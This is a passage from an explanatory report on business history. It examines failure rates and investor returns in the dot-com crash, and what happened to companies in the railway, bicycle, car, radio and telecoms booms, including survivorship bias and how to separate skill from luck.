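As in Cochrane's data, the survival rate depends heavily on how acquisitions are counted. Nearly two-thirds of the companies in Cockburn and Wagner's sample had left Nasdaq, but only a quarter of them had failed. Even that quarter includes companies that Nasdaq removed because their shares had stayed below $1, some of which may have continued in business. Kauffman and Wang's sample includes 19 companies that listed only after 2001 and so were not yet public during the worst of the crash.

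Most of the acquisitions do not appear to have been sales of failing companies. When Kauffman and Wang also counted a merger or acquisition as a failure if the company's sales had fallen by at least 20% over the previous year, they added 12 failures to the original 25, for a failure rate of 28%. Cockburn and Wagner found that companies that merged had fairly stable sales and improving operating results in the quarters before the merger, while those that failed had falling sales and were rapidly running out of cash. These figures do not show whether shareholders made money on the acquisitions.

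Failure rates also varied by type of business. Among the companies Cockburn and Wagner studied, 28% of those selling internet services failed, compared with 19% of those selling ordinary computer software. The software companies were older when they listed (nearly nine years on average, compared with under five) and close to breaking even, while the internet service companies were losing an average of $9.5 million a quarter.

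### What happened to share prices

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on the exchange, peaked on 10 March 2000 and had fallen 78% by 9 October 2002. Goldfarb and colleagues put the loss in market value at $4.4 trillion. After a 78% fall, an index has to rise by about 355% to recover, and the Nasdaq did not close above its old record until April 2015.

The finance professors Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson calculated in *DotCom Mania* (2003) that internet shares returned more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost all of that gain by the end of 2000. Losing a 1,000% gain means falling 91% from the peak.

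Bankruptcies cannot account for most of that loss. Suppose all the companies had the same value at the peak, a quarter of them became worthless, as in Cockburn and Wagner's sample, and the group as a whole lost 91%. The three-quarters that did not fail must then have lost 88% on average. An investor who knew in advance which companies would not fail, and bought all of them at the peak, would have done only slightly better than one who bought every company.

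*Initial Public Offerings*, by the University of Florida finance professor Jay Ritter (2025), covers 9,181 first share offerings by American companies between 1980 and 2023, including 856 in 1999 and 2000. Comparing his averages with and without those two years gives estimates for the 856. Their shares rose by about 65% on the first day of trading, against 14% for offerings in other years. People who bought at the end of that day and held for three years lost roughly half their money on average, while the whole stock market lost about 21%. The one-half figure is approximate because Ritter's average for the other years starts from the offer price, so the calculation has to remove the first-day gain.

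The first-day gain went to investors who got shares at the offer price, and investment banks mostly reserved those shares for their own clients. The public usually had to buy on the exchange at the higher price.

Technology companies that listed in other years returned an average of 73% over three years from the offer price, 26 percentage points more than the market. Across all industries and years, companies that were unprofitable before listing did worse if their sales were low. Those with annual sales below $100 million in 2024 prices lost an average of 10% in the three years after their first day of trading, trailing the market by 40 points. Those with higher sales gained an average of 27%, trailing it by two points.

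### What venture investors earned

Venture investors who bought early did much better than people who bought shares on the stock market in 1999 and 2000. Hendershott (2004) studied more than 435 venture-backed dot-coms in *Net value*. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, he found that each dollar invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, after most of the crash. Almost all of the gain came from investments in a handful of companies between 1995 and 1997, so the rest of the money as a whole earned little or nothing.

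The $1.80 is the value on one day, and part of it was in shares that could still fall. The Nasdaq fell another 43% before its low in October 2002, but investors who kept the Amazon shares they held at the end of 2001 eventually made very large gains. The valuation date matters a great deal when a few companies account for most of the total.

Hendershott's result seems to contradict the heavy losses that Goldfarb and colleagues found among their 138 companies. A few enormous winners that appear in only one of the samples could explain most of the difference. Funds that invested in 1999 also usually paid more for each company than earlier funds had, and had less time to sell before the crash.

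### Eight well-known companies

The prices below are closing prices in dollars, adjusted for share splits through 2025 but not for dividends. For Pets.com and Webvan, the peak is the highest price on the first day of trading.

| Company | Peak | Low by the end of 2002 | Fall | First close above the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.33 (December 1999) | 0.30 (September 2001) | 94% | October 2009 |
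| Cisco | 80 (March 2000) | 8.60 (October 2002) | 89% | December 2025 |
| Intel | 75 (August 2000) | 13 (October 2002) | 82% | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Microsoft | 60 (December 1999) | 21 (December 2000) | 65% | October 2016 |
| Qualcomm | 90 (January 2000) | 12 (2002) | 87% | Late 2019 |
| Yahoo | 119 (January 2000) | 4 (September 2001) | 97% | Never |
| Pets.com | 14 (February 2000) | 0.19 (November 2000) | 99% | Closed in 2000 |
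| Webvan | 34 (November 1999) | 0.06 (July 2001) | Over 99% | Bankrupt in 2001 |

The companies in the table were chosen in hindsight and for their fame, so it does not give a base rate. Even among these successful companies, investors who bought at the peak waited almost ten years to break even on Amazon, almost 17 on Microsoft and almost 20 on Qualcomm. Microsoft remained very profitable throughout, yet its shares fell to $15 in March 2009, well below their low in the dot-com crash.

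Amazon is the one clear case in which buying at the peak still paid off. A $1,000 investment at the peak was worth $56 in September 2001 and about $43,000 at the end of 2025, a return of more than 15% a year. Few investors would have held on throughout that period after losing 94% of their money in a company that did not earn a full-year profit until 2003.

Cisco succeeded as a business, but that did little for investors who paid too much for its shares. It sold the equipment that directs traffic around the internet, so its sales did not depend on any particular website succeeding. Its yearly revenue tripled from $19 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2025. But at the peak, investors valued Cisco at about $550 billion, roughly 200 times its profit for the year. Its shares did not close above their old record until 10 December 2025, more than 25 years later. American consumer prices had risen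 by about 90% by then, so after inflation a share was worth only a little more than half as much as at the peak. Dividends, which Cisco began paying in 2011, made up part of the difference.

Yahoo survived for many years and had hundreds of millions of users. Its value peaked at about $125 billion, but in 2017 it sold its main internet business to Verizon for about $4.5 billion.

Pets.com, an online shop for pet supplies, announced that it was closing nine months after listing its shares. Webvan, an online grocer, lasted 20 months after its listing. In the first half of 1999 it had revenue of $395,000 and lost $35.1 million, according to Laseter, Kirsch and Goldfarb. It nevertheless signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated distribution centres across the country. It built three, which never ran at more than about 40% of their capacity. Selling groceries online could be profitable. FreshDirect,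 which started later and served only the New York area, had 250,000 customers and was making a profit by 2006.

### Winners that were not for sale in March 2000

Some of the companies that gained most from the internet had not yet listed their shares at the peak, and others did not exist. Google started in 1998 and raised $25 million from two venture capital firms in 1999, but the public could not buy its shares until August 2004. Netflix listed in May 2002. Facebook started in 2004 and listed in May 2012. Newegg, an online electronics shop, opened in 2001 and by 2005 was the second-largest online-only American retailer, with sales of $1.3 billion.

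Someone who correctly predicted in March 2000 that internet search would become one of the most profitable businesses in history could not have bought Google on the stock market, because it had not yet listed. The obvious choices were Yahoo, whose shares were about to lose most of their value, and Excite@Home, which went bankrupt in 2001. An investor who waited for Google to list and bought at the offer price of $85 had more than 140 times the original investment by the end of 2025. Facebook shares bought at the offer price of $38 were worth about 17 times as much by then.

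These later arrivals also helped the Nasdaq recover. The index included Google and Facebook when it passed its old record in 2015, so its recovery does not mean that the companies of March 2000 had recovered. Someone who owned the whole index got a share of the newcomers as they listed, but someone who bought a selection of dot-coms at the peak and kept it did not.

Nvidia was one of the biggest winners of all, though hardly anyone would have bought it as an internet company, since it then made graphics chips for computer games. It listed in January 1999 and ended its first day at about $20 a share. By the end of 2025, after adjusting for splits, its shares were worth about 4,500 times as much, mostly because of demand for its AI chips. Suppose an investor had put equal sums into all 856 companies that listed in 1999 and 2000, each at the end of its first day, and never sold. Nvidia alone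 would have made the portfolio worth more than five times the total investment, even if the other 855 companies had become worthless. Three-year average returns miss nearly all of that gain, and the investor would have had to hold the shares through a fall of about 90% in 2002 to get it.

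## Why did the dot-com winners win, and how much was luck?

Amazon and Google had real strengths, but other companies with similar strengths failed, and Amazon might not have survived without a bond sale three weeks before the market peaked. People usually say the winners succeeded because they entered first, grew fast, benefited from network effects, had cash when funding stopped, or kept their costs per order low. Each of these explains little until we know whether it was also true of the losers.

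### Entering first

Amazon opened in July 1995, but Book Stacks Unlimited, a company in Cleveland, had sold books online since 1992. Google came several years after Lycos, Excite and AltaVista.

Before the dot-com boom, most research suggested that pioneers had an advantage. Much of it relied on PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of about 30%, and almost half of them led their markets. But PIMS covered only surviving businesses, and each business classified itself as a pioneer or not. 52% said they were pioneers, including some that competed directly with each other in the same product category.

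Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, avoided both problems by using sources written when each market was new. They searched 450 articles and 125 books for the first company to sell in each of 50 product categories, from safety razors to personal computers. They preferred writers with no stake in the answer and checked sources against each other. Old records can correct later memories. In 1965, for example, a magazine called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

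Fourteen of the categories, such as soap and flour, were too old for anyone to identify the pioneer. The results for the other 36 looked very different from those in PIMS:

| | Pioneers in the old records | Self-described pioneers in PIMS | Early leaders in the old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | Not covered | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | About 30% | 28% |
| Still or now the market leader | 11% | Almost half | 53% |

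Failures account for about half of the gap between 10% and 30%. The surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, and including the 47% that failed, with a share of zero, lowers the average to 10%. Most of the rest of the gap probably comes from later entrants being mistaken for pioneers. Early leaders, the companies with the largest share when a market begins to grow quickly, entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Their average share was close to that of the supposed pioneers in PIMS, so Golder and Tellis suspect that successful latecomers had come to regard themselves as pioneers. For example, an earlier study had listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years before it.

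These figures do not show that entering late is safer. Among later entrants, Golder and Tellis give a failure rate only for those that became early leaders, and a company that already leads a growing market has survived the most dangerous years. They also studied only products that caught on, which leaves out pioneers of products that nobody wanted, so the true failure rate for pioneers is probably above 47%. But they measured market share, not profit, and some pioneers may have made good money before they left the market.

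### Growing fast, and the cost of each order

Kozmo, which delivered snacks and videos by bicycle courier within an hour, grew faster than Amazon for a time. Its registered customers increased by 30% a month in 1999, according to CNNMoney's *Kozmo.com files for IPO* (2000). At that rate, they would multiply 23-fold in a year. Yet Kozmo had revenue of only $3.5 million in 1999 and lost about $29 million. It closed in April 2001.

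Whether growth helps depends on what each order earns:

profit = number of orders × (gross profit per order − cost of filling and delivering it) − fixed costs

If the figure in brackets is positive, enough orders will cover the fixed costs, but if it is negative, every new order adds to the loss. In 2000, Houston, Chung and colleagues estimated in *The last mile to nowhere* that Kozmo spent about $10 to deliver an average order of $15, so it would have needed a gross margin of 67% just to pay for delivery. More customers would not have helped much, because a courier can carry only a few orders at a time.

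Webvan had larger orders but ran its own fleet of vans. InternetNews' *Webvan* put its gross profit at $15 on an average order of $81 in late 1999. Its vans made 2.2 to 2.4 deliveries an hour, Knowledge at Wharton reported, and a sceptic quoted in The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001) put a driver's pay at $25 to $35 an hour. On those figures, the driver alone cost about $11 to $15 per order, leaving little or nothing for the van, the warehouse or the packers. Webvan also promised prices up to 5% below supermarkets' and free delivery on orders of $50 or more, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco*.

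Webvan's plan depended on high volume. The company expected each warehouse to fill 8,000 orders a day averaging $103, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Webvan*. An analyst in Supermarket News' *Webvan Vanguard* thought 3,300 orders of $95 would be enough to break even before depreciation and interest. Georgia Tech's description of one warehouse gives about 3,000 orders a day. Customers who tried the service often came back, and by late 2000 the average order had risen to $112, but each neighbourhood had too few customers to keep the vans busy.

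Amazon gave most of its parcels to carriers whose vans already visited its customers' streets, but its costs still looked unsound in 1999. For every $100 of sales that year, it earned $18 in gross profit and spent $25 on marketing and filling orders, according to its annual report for 2000 (Amazon, 2001). In 2000 it earned $24 and spent $22. An investor at the height of the boom who required gross profit to cover these costs would have rejected Amazon along with Webvan.

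Keeping costs under control did not guarantee survival. HomeGrocer, an online grocer in Seattle, used ordinary racks in its warehouses, while Webvan used automated carousels. Terry Drayton, one of HomeGrocer's founders, told The Seattle Times that three of its warehouses had been on track to bring in more cash than they spent by the end of 2000. Webvan bought the company that September, paying entirely in shares. In early 2001 the former HomeGrocer warehouse in Fullerton, California, reached positive cash flow while still running on HomeGrocer's technology. Drayton had an interest in defending his old company, but the Fullerton result supports his claim. HomeGrocer's business still disappeared with Webvan's.

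Kozmo's costs also improved. Its average order had reached $28 when it closed its Houston and San Diego operations in January 2001, as Just Food reported, and it claimed to be profitable in New York, Boston and San Francisco. But it had spent $30 million a month at its peak, according to The Register (2001), and the $25 million it raised in December 2000 did not last long enough.

### Network effects

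A service has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as others join. eBay is the clearest dot-com example, since buyers and sellers attract each other. Amazon already had millions of customers when it opened a rival auction site in 1999, but it failed to draw the market away from eBay.

Network effects help whichever company gets ahead, so they do not explain why that company got ahead. They also harm its competitors. Many of the nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses hoped to become the eBay of steel or chemicals, but each industry had room for only a few. theGlobe.com, an early social network, had a famous stock market debut in 1998 and closed its site in 2001. Facebook started in 2004 and succeeded with a similar network effect.

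Founders often claimed network effects for businesses that had none, and Houston and colleagues pointed out that home delivery was one such business. A Kozmo customer gained nothing when a stranger across town signed up. Amazon's shop had weak network effects at most. *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001) described online selling as a business with high fixed costs and low variable costs, in which large companies have an advantage and medium-sized ones struggle.

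### Cash when funding stopped

On 16 February 2000 Amazon completed the sale of €690 million of convertible bonds (Amazon, 2000). The Nasdaq peaked 23 days later. The bonds paid 6.875% interest a year and were due in 2010. Holders could exchange them for shares at about €105 each, well above the market price at the time.

The bond sale brought Amazon $681 million, or about $665 million after costs. Amazon's cash and marketable securities rose from $706 million at the end of 1999 to $1.1 billion at the end of 2000. But a retailer's cash is highest just after Christmas, when customers have paid but the retailer hasn't yet paid its suppliers. By the end of March 2001, the total had fallen to $643 million, according to Amazon's first-quarter results (Amazon, 2001). With the same spending but no bond sale, Amazon would have had almost nothing left, even after saving roughly $50 million in interest.

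Amazon would presumably have cut its spending sooner if it had had less money. In early 2001 it announced 1,300 job cuts, 15% of its workforce. But cuts take time, and suppliers might not have waited. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, wrote in mid-2000 that Amazon might already have gone out of business without the bond sale.

Suria, Tung and Kim (2001), in *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues*, argued that investors should look at Amazon's working capital rather than its cash, which had held up partly because the company owed its suppliers more. Working capital, meaning cash, inventory and other short-term assets minus the bills due within a year, had fallen from about $704 million in March 2000 to $386 million in December. They expected nervous suppliers to demand faster payment in the second half of 2001, and forecast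 that cash and securities would fall to $125 million by the end of that year. They thought Amazon was very unlikely to be able to borrow much more.

Amazon instead ended 2001 with nearly $1 billion. Its operating profit in the last quarter, before interest and some other charges, was $59 million, compared with the roughly $27 million that Suria and colleagues had forecast. It also received $100 million from the internet company AOL, and Suria and colleagues had said that an investment by a partner could prove them wrong. Their forecast failed, but Amazon may still have been in danger. If enough suppliers had believed the report and demanded early payment, they could have caused the shortage it predicted.

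Amazon's bond sale in early 2000 involved both judgement and luck. An analyst quoted in Publishers Weekly (2000) said Amazon wanted an "additional buffer" against expected losses, which was a prudent reason to borrow. But Amazon had also sold bonds in May 1998 and February 1999, so it did not need to foresee the crash to borrow again in early 2000. A company that borrowed as regularly but planned its sale for that summer would probably have found few lenders.

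Money alone did not save Webvan, which had accumulated losses of $612.7 million by the end of 2000, according to E-Commerce Times, almost as much as Amazon's bond sale raised. Among the 788 dot-coms in the venture fund's files, those that had raised more money did not clearly last longer. Cash probably mattered most to companies that, like Amazon but unlike Webvan, were close to covering their costs when funding stopped. Bezos thought Pets.com and the furniture shop living.com might have reached the necessary size if funding had lasted longer, though nobody can check that.

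### Google and the earlier search engines

Google entered the search market late, raised much less money than Amazon and was profitable by 2001. The usual explanation for its success is a better product. Earlier search engines relied mainly on the words in a page, while Google also counted the links to it from other pages and gave more weight to links from important pages. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes such innovation as one of the main ways latecomers overtake pioneers, and cites Gillette, which overtook the first maker of safety razors.

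But a better ranking method was not enough. Teoma, another search engine, also analysed links, and the larger Ask Jeeves bought it in 2001. Good search also needed a source of revenue. Google became rich by letting companies bid to appear beside particular searches, a model GoTo.com had introduced in 1998. Google combined its ranking method with this advertising and kept its home page free of the news, horoscopes and shopping that filled its competitors' sites.

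Google's competitors also helped it. Yahoo used Google's search results on its own site from 2000 to 2004 and so introduced millions of people to a future rival. In 1999 Google's founders reportedly offered to sell the company to Excite for about $1 million, and Excite declined. If Excite had accepted, Google's technology might have disappeared when Excite@Home went bankrupt two years later. Google's product was better than its competitors', but neither its founders nor the people best placed to judge it knew how much it was worth.

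### Why bold strategies look better than they are

Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that managers who learn from existing companies will tend to overrate risky practices, because the companies that took risks and failed are no longer there to observe. A practice can therefore look profitable even if it doesn't improve average performance. Business books make the problem worse because they focus on the most successful survivors.

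Suppose 1,000 companies follow a bold strategy and another 1,000 follow a cautious one. Each bold company has a 5% chance of returning 20 times the money invested in it and otherwise returns nothing. Each cautious company has a 50% chance of doubling the money, a 30% chance of returning it and a 20% chance of returning nothing. If the results match the odds exactly, they are:

| Value of each $1 invested | Bold companies | Cautious companies |
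|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50 | 0 |
| $2 | 0 | 500 |
| $1 | 0 | 300 |
| $0 | 950 | 200 |
| **Average** | **$1.00** | **$1.30** |

The cautious strategy is better on average and much safer. But all 50 companies that returned more than ten times the money were bold, so a book about the greatest successes would recommend boldness. Someone who compared all the survivors would reach the same conclusion, since the bold ones returned $20 on average and the cautious ones about $1.63. Few people write books about the 1,150 failures, and the bold strategy produced 950 of them, or 83%.

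Suppose instead that each successful bold company returned 30 times the money. The bold strategy would then average $1.50 and be the better choice for an investor who could buy many companies. The list of great successes would still contain the same 50 names, so studying it cannot show whether boldness pays. That depends on how many bold companies failed, and in this example the bold strategy is better only if the winners return more than 26 times the money.

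Even when the record is complete, people can describe it in a biased way. Denrell told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. Amazon's spending on warehouses before it had the orders to fill them now looks farsighted, but Webvan did the same and failed.

### People who predicted the winners

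Denrell and Fang (2010) showed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Good forecasters know that their information is unreliable and that extreme events are rare, so they seldom predict one. People who overreact to what they see predict extreme events often, and so make most of the correct predictions of them. Someone who bought Amazon early and held on may therefore not be a good person to ask about AI companies.

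People who remember only correct predictions can mistake the worse of two forecasters for the much better one. Suppose that growth across markets averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that forecasters see a signal equal to true growth plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is half the signal. A careful forecaster who uses it has a typical error of about 7 points, while one who takes the signal at face value has a typical error of 10. Over 10,000 forecasts, the careful forecaster will predict growth above 25% about twice and be right about once. The other will predict it about 390 times and be right about 39 times.

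Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments and in three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts published in the *Wall Street Journal*. Experts who had been right when they went against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the whole period, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. A critic at Daily Speculations objected that three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, was too short a period and that the measure of accuracy was unusual. The objection has some force, and forecasting inflation is quite different from choosing start-ups. The argument from the model does not depend on that data, but it applies only to people who differ in how strongly they react to similar information. An investor with much better information than everyone else would also make more correct extreme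 predictions.

### Separating skill from luck

Skill may also have mattered, and one way to separate it from luck is to look for repeated success. If each bold company has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck alone, a founder who starts two has a 1 in 400 chance of succeeding with both. Two successes are better evidence of skill than one, although if 1,000 founders each tried twice, about two or three would still succeed both times by luck. A first success also makes it easier to raise money and hire people for the second attempt, so the attempts are not independent.

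Amazon's record is mixed. It later built a second very large business in cloud computing, which is hard to explain by luck alone. But in 1999 and 2000 it spent $432 million in cash on stakes in other companies, including Pets.com, living.com and HomeGrocer, and it put $60 million into Kozmo, according to IT World Canada (2001). By the end of 2000 it valued all its remaining stakes at $128 million, including shares it had received as payment for its services. Bezos admitted that he had relied too long on the idea that the internet was a "land rush". Amazon's managers had better information than almost any outside investor, but they could not tell which other online shops would succeed.

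Comparing similar companies can also help, because there are fewer possible explanations for their different results. Webvan and HomeGrocer sold the same goods in the same years, so HomeGrocer's warehouse design probably contributed to the better cash flow at Fullerton. One pair is still weak evidence, since the local customers may also have differed. Amazon and eToys shared a strategy but are a poorer match, because Amazon had started earlier, sold more kinds of goods and had far more cash.

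Predictions recorded in advance avoid hindsight. Houston and colleagues published their doubts about Webvan, Kozmo and Urbanfetch in 2000, while all three were still operating, and gave reasons that others could check. All three had given up home delivery by the summer of 2001. That is more convincing than an explanation written afterwards, but almost anyone who was pessimistic about dot-coms in 2000 turned out to be right about most of them. Houston and colleagues also suggested that Webvan and Amazon together might dominate online shopping. Suria and colleagues, who were just as careful, were wrong about Amazon. Judging a forecaster's skill would require scoring all of their predictions, including those about forgotten companies.

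## What happened to companies in the railway, bicycle, car, radio and telecoms booms?

Railways, bicycles, cars, radio and fibre-optic networks all succeeded as technologies, but most of the companies that rushed into them disappeared. People who bought shares near the top of these booms usually lost money, even in companies that survived. The booms differed more in what they left behind and who owned it.

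### British railways in the 1840s

Just over 40 companies ran Britain's railways in 1843, with an average of 36 miles of track each, according to *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015). Good harvests and rising railway dividends then set off a rush of new projects. The Times estimated that there were 1,263 in 1845 alone, according to *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012). Most never laid any track. By 1850 the vast majority of the new companies had merged with another railway, leased out their line or closed.

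An index of railway shares peaked on 8 August 1845 and had fallen 66% by April 1850. Campbell and Turner also calculated returns including dividends for the Great Western Railway, an established company. An investment of £1,000 in February 1843 grew to £1,817 in two years but was worth £979 by March 1848. Someone who bought in February 1845 had lost 46% in about three years.

Unlike most famous dot-com failures, the railways made a profit, though a much smaller one than investors had expected. Dividends across the industry rose from 4.7% of the money invested in 1843 to 7.0% in 1847, then fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850. Many shareholders had hoped for 10%, but Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, found that the official forecasts for new lines came to only about 7%. Combining Odlyzko's estimates shows how even that became 2.5%:

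| | Forecast | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building one mile | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £2,280 | £1,500 |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 39% | 50% |
| Yearly profit per mile | £1,390 | £750 |
| Return on the money invested | 7% | 2.5% |

Either the higher building cost or the lower revenue alone would have cut the return to about 4.6%. Some lines did worse. The East Anglian Railway's promoters planned 87 miles of track for £764,400 but built 68 miles for £1,247,382.

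Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that false accounts hid the railways' poor results for a while but did not cause them. Building costs stayed high after the collapse, even though shareholders were watching much more closely. Popular accounts often blame the poor results on fraud, especially by George Hudson, the most powerful railway director of the time.

Competition did more damage. In 1843 passengers on 85% of routes had no rival company to choose, but by 1850 this was true of only 66% of the established companies' routes. Many of the new lines also served thinly populated areas. Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Shareholders might have earned most if no company had expanded, but any company that didn't expand would have lost traffic to rivals that did. Larger networks earned better returns than smaller ones in 1850, which supports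 this explanation, although the comparison covers only 17 companies.

Researchers disagree about whether investors should have seen the losses coming. British railways earned revenues of £6.2 million in the year to June 1845. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, calculates that investors' plans implied annual revenues of £30 million to £50 million by 1850, when Britain's economy produced about £500 million a year. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, found that share prices were consistent with dividends over the short term and that investors failed to predict only the longer-term changes. Both can be right, because most of a railway's value depended on profits many years away, so an investor could have forecast the next dividend correctly and still paid far too much.

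People who subscribed for shares before trading began made the biggest gains, since prices often jumped on the first day. Merchants, manufacturers and people who lived near a line chose better investments than average, but members of the committees promoting new railways tended to invest in lines that were less successful in the long run, so they may have believed their own forecasts. According to Odlyzko, investors nearly always did well if they lent money to railways, held preference shares (which receive dividends before ordinary shares) or owned a line that a larger company bought. The larger companies' ordinary shareholders paid for many of those gains.

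An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, had ended better. By January 1840, shareholders had spent £18.0 million on a group of lines that were then worth £14.9 million (Odlyzko 2010, *This time is different*). Within five years, railway dividends were well above the 3% that government bonds paid, and investors regarded the lines as a success. That experience helped persuade them to ignore the warnings of 1845.

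### British bicycle makers in the 1890s

Air-filled tyres and better frames made cycling popular in the 1890s, and promoters formed 671 bicycle, tyre, tube and motor companies between January 1895 and June 1897. In *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, Quinn (2016) built an index of bicycle shares that more than tripled between January and May 1896, then lost 76% by the end of 1898. The industry went into recession as cycling became less fashionable and American competitors sold cheaper bicycles. In Birmingham, the centre of the trade, 54% of the bicycle companies operating in 1896 had gone by 1900.

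Quinn also traced 141 companies whose share prices appeared in newspapers. Two never issued their shares. The table shows what eventually happened to the other 139. It gives final share prices as a percentage of the nominal value, usually £1, that the original subscribers paid.

| Fate | Companies | Average final share price |
|---|---|---|
| Went bankrupt | 43 | 4% |
| Closed voluntarily | 32 | 44% |
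| Reorganised as a new company | 27 | 42% |
| Merged | 17 | 276% |
| Closed for unknown reasons | 20 | 21% |

Of the 134 companies with a known closing date, 113 had gone by 1910 and 21 lasted longer. The averages in the table leave out those 21, whose shares stood at 42% of nominal value in December 1903, below the 51% average for the companies that had gone. Unusually, looking only at the survivors of this boom would make investors' results seem slightly worse, because a few of the others were bought at very high prices in 1896 and 1897. The figures leave out dividends, and people who bought shares during the boom often paid much more than the nominal value.

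The Pneumatic Tyre Company was one of the businesses that found a buyer in time. Promoters bought it in April 1896 for £3 million, ten times its nominal capital, and a month later offered it to the public as the Dunlop Company for £5 million. Dunlop lasted until 1985, but its shares had fallen to 30% of nominal value by the end of 1903.

Quinn and Turner (2025), in *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble?*, compared the shareholder lists of 25 bicycle companies before and after the peak to find out who sold in time. Directors and people in the bicycle trade had cut their holdings substantially. The number of shareholders who were wealthy gentlemen living near a stock exchange had risen, and many of them traded often. At 11 companies outside the bicycle industry that had not crashed, directors had increased their share of ownership. All 25 bicycle companies later failed or reorganised at a heavy loss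 to shareholders, so the study shows that insiders left bad companies early, but not that they could identify good ones.

Most of the companies that succeeded in the long term moved into other products. Rover and Riley made cars, Triumph made motorcycles, and Dunlop made tyres for other vehicles. Raleigh became a global bicycle maker, but only after a private buyer acquired it during a financial crisis in 1908.

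### American carmakers

More than 700 companies entered the American car industry. Steven Klepper, an economist who studied the early history of industries, wrote that the number of producers peaked at about 270 in 1909. Fewer than a dozen remained by 1941, although sales had grown enormously. Buffett's count of at least 2,000 carmakers probably includes many that never sold more than a few cars.

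A shakeout is a sharp fall in the number of producers while an industry keeps growing. Klepper argues that shakeouts happen because large companies gain more from improving how they make things. Suppose a new machine costs $200,000 a year and saves $10 on each car. It would save $1 million a year for a company making 100,000 cars but only $10,000 for one making 1,000, so only the larger company should buy it. That company can then cut its price, sell more cars and afford the next improvement. Small companies start to lose money at the lower price, and new ones stop entering. Ford reduced the price of its Model T touring car from $850 in 1908 to $360 in 1916, while its yearly output grew from about 10,000 cars to about half a million.

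Klepper's gradual process fits the shakeout in cars better than a single major invention does. Other economists have suggested that such an invention sets off a shakeout by making large factories much more efficient. The obvious candidate in cars is Ford's moving assembly line, but Ford introduced it in 1913, when the number of producers had already been falling for several years.

Klepper and Kenneth Simons found that early entrants tended to last longer in cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. This is compatible with the high failure rate that Golder and Tellis found among pioneers, since a company can enter early without being first. For example, the Duryea company was selling cars in 1896 and closed within a few years, while Ford started in 1903. Carmakers whose founders had made bicycles, carriages or engines also survived longer on average than those whose founders had no related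 background.

No share index shows what investors in all these companies earned. Many carmakers were private. They needed little outside money because they bought parts on credit and sold finished cars for cash. Ford's original shareholders put in about $28,000 in cash in 1903. In 1919 the Ford family paid about $106 million for the roughly 41% of the company it did not already own. The public could not buy Ford shares until 1956.

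People could buy shares in General Motors, which became the largest carmaker. Its shares fell about 90% between September 1929 and the summer of 1932, even though the company made a profit every year. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell almost as far, so the fall in General Motors shares is weak evidence about cars in particular. The car boom is also the one in which a few survivors became giants and stayed giants for decades.

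### Radio in the 1920s

Several hundred American companies were making radio sets by the mid-1920s, and most were gone ten years later. Even market leaders failed. Grigsby-Grunow, whose Majestic radios were among the best-selling sets in 1929, went bankrupt in 1934. Atwater Kent, the largest maker a few years earlier, closed its factory in 1936.

RCA had a much stronger position because it controlled important patents and owned NBC, the first large national broadcasting network. From 1927 it charged many competitors 7.5% of their sales to use the patents, so it earned money even when customers chose another brand. But investors had paid too much for these advantages, and the shares lost 97% between 1929 and 1932. Even someone who had bought in January 1926 was down 65% by 1932, and RCA had not yet paid a dividend on its ordinary shares.

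Television later helped RCA's shares recover, but few people who bought them in 1929 could have counted on that. Other radio makers also moved into television, and Klepper and Simons found that radio makers dominated the early television industry. As with bicycles, the skills companies developed in the first boom were often most useful in the next one.

### Telecoms networks from 1996 to 2002

Several hundred companies entered American telecommunications after Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, and dozens had gone bankrupt by 2003. Odlyzko estimates that the industry invested about $150 billion, compared with $10 billion to $20 billion of physical investment by the dot-coms. About $100 billion went into long-distance fibre, most of which nobody needed at the time.

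The companies justified this spending with forecasts of internet traffic. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, claimed that traffic was growing about tenfold each year. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the oceans, claimed that it was doubling each year. Over five years, tenfold annual growth multiplies traffic by 100,000, while annual doubling multiplies it by 32. Both companies were describing the same internet, so investors could have seen that at least one claim was badly wrong. The lower figure was much closer to the truth. Meanwhile, new equipment greatly increased how much data each strand of fibre could carry. By 2001, less than 5% of the long-distance fibre in the United States was in use.

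Prices for network capacity collapsed, but the companies still had to pay interest on their loans. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, after admitting to an accounting fraud that investigators eventually put at $11 billion. Shareholders in both lost everything, while most WorldCom bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. Global Crossing's founder, Gary Winnick, had sold more than $700 million of shares before the collapse.

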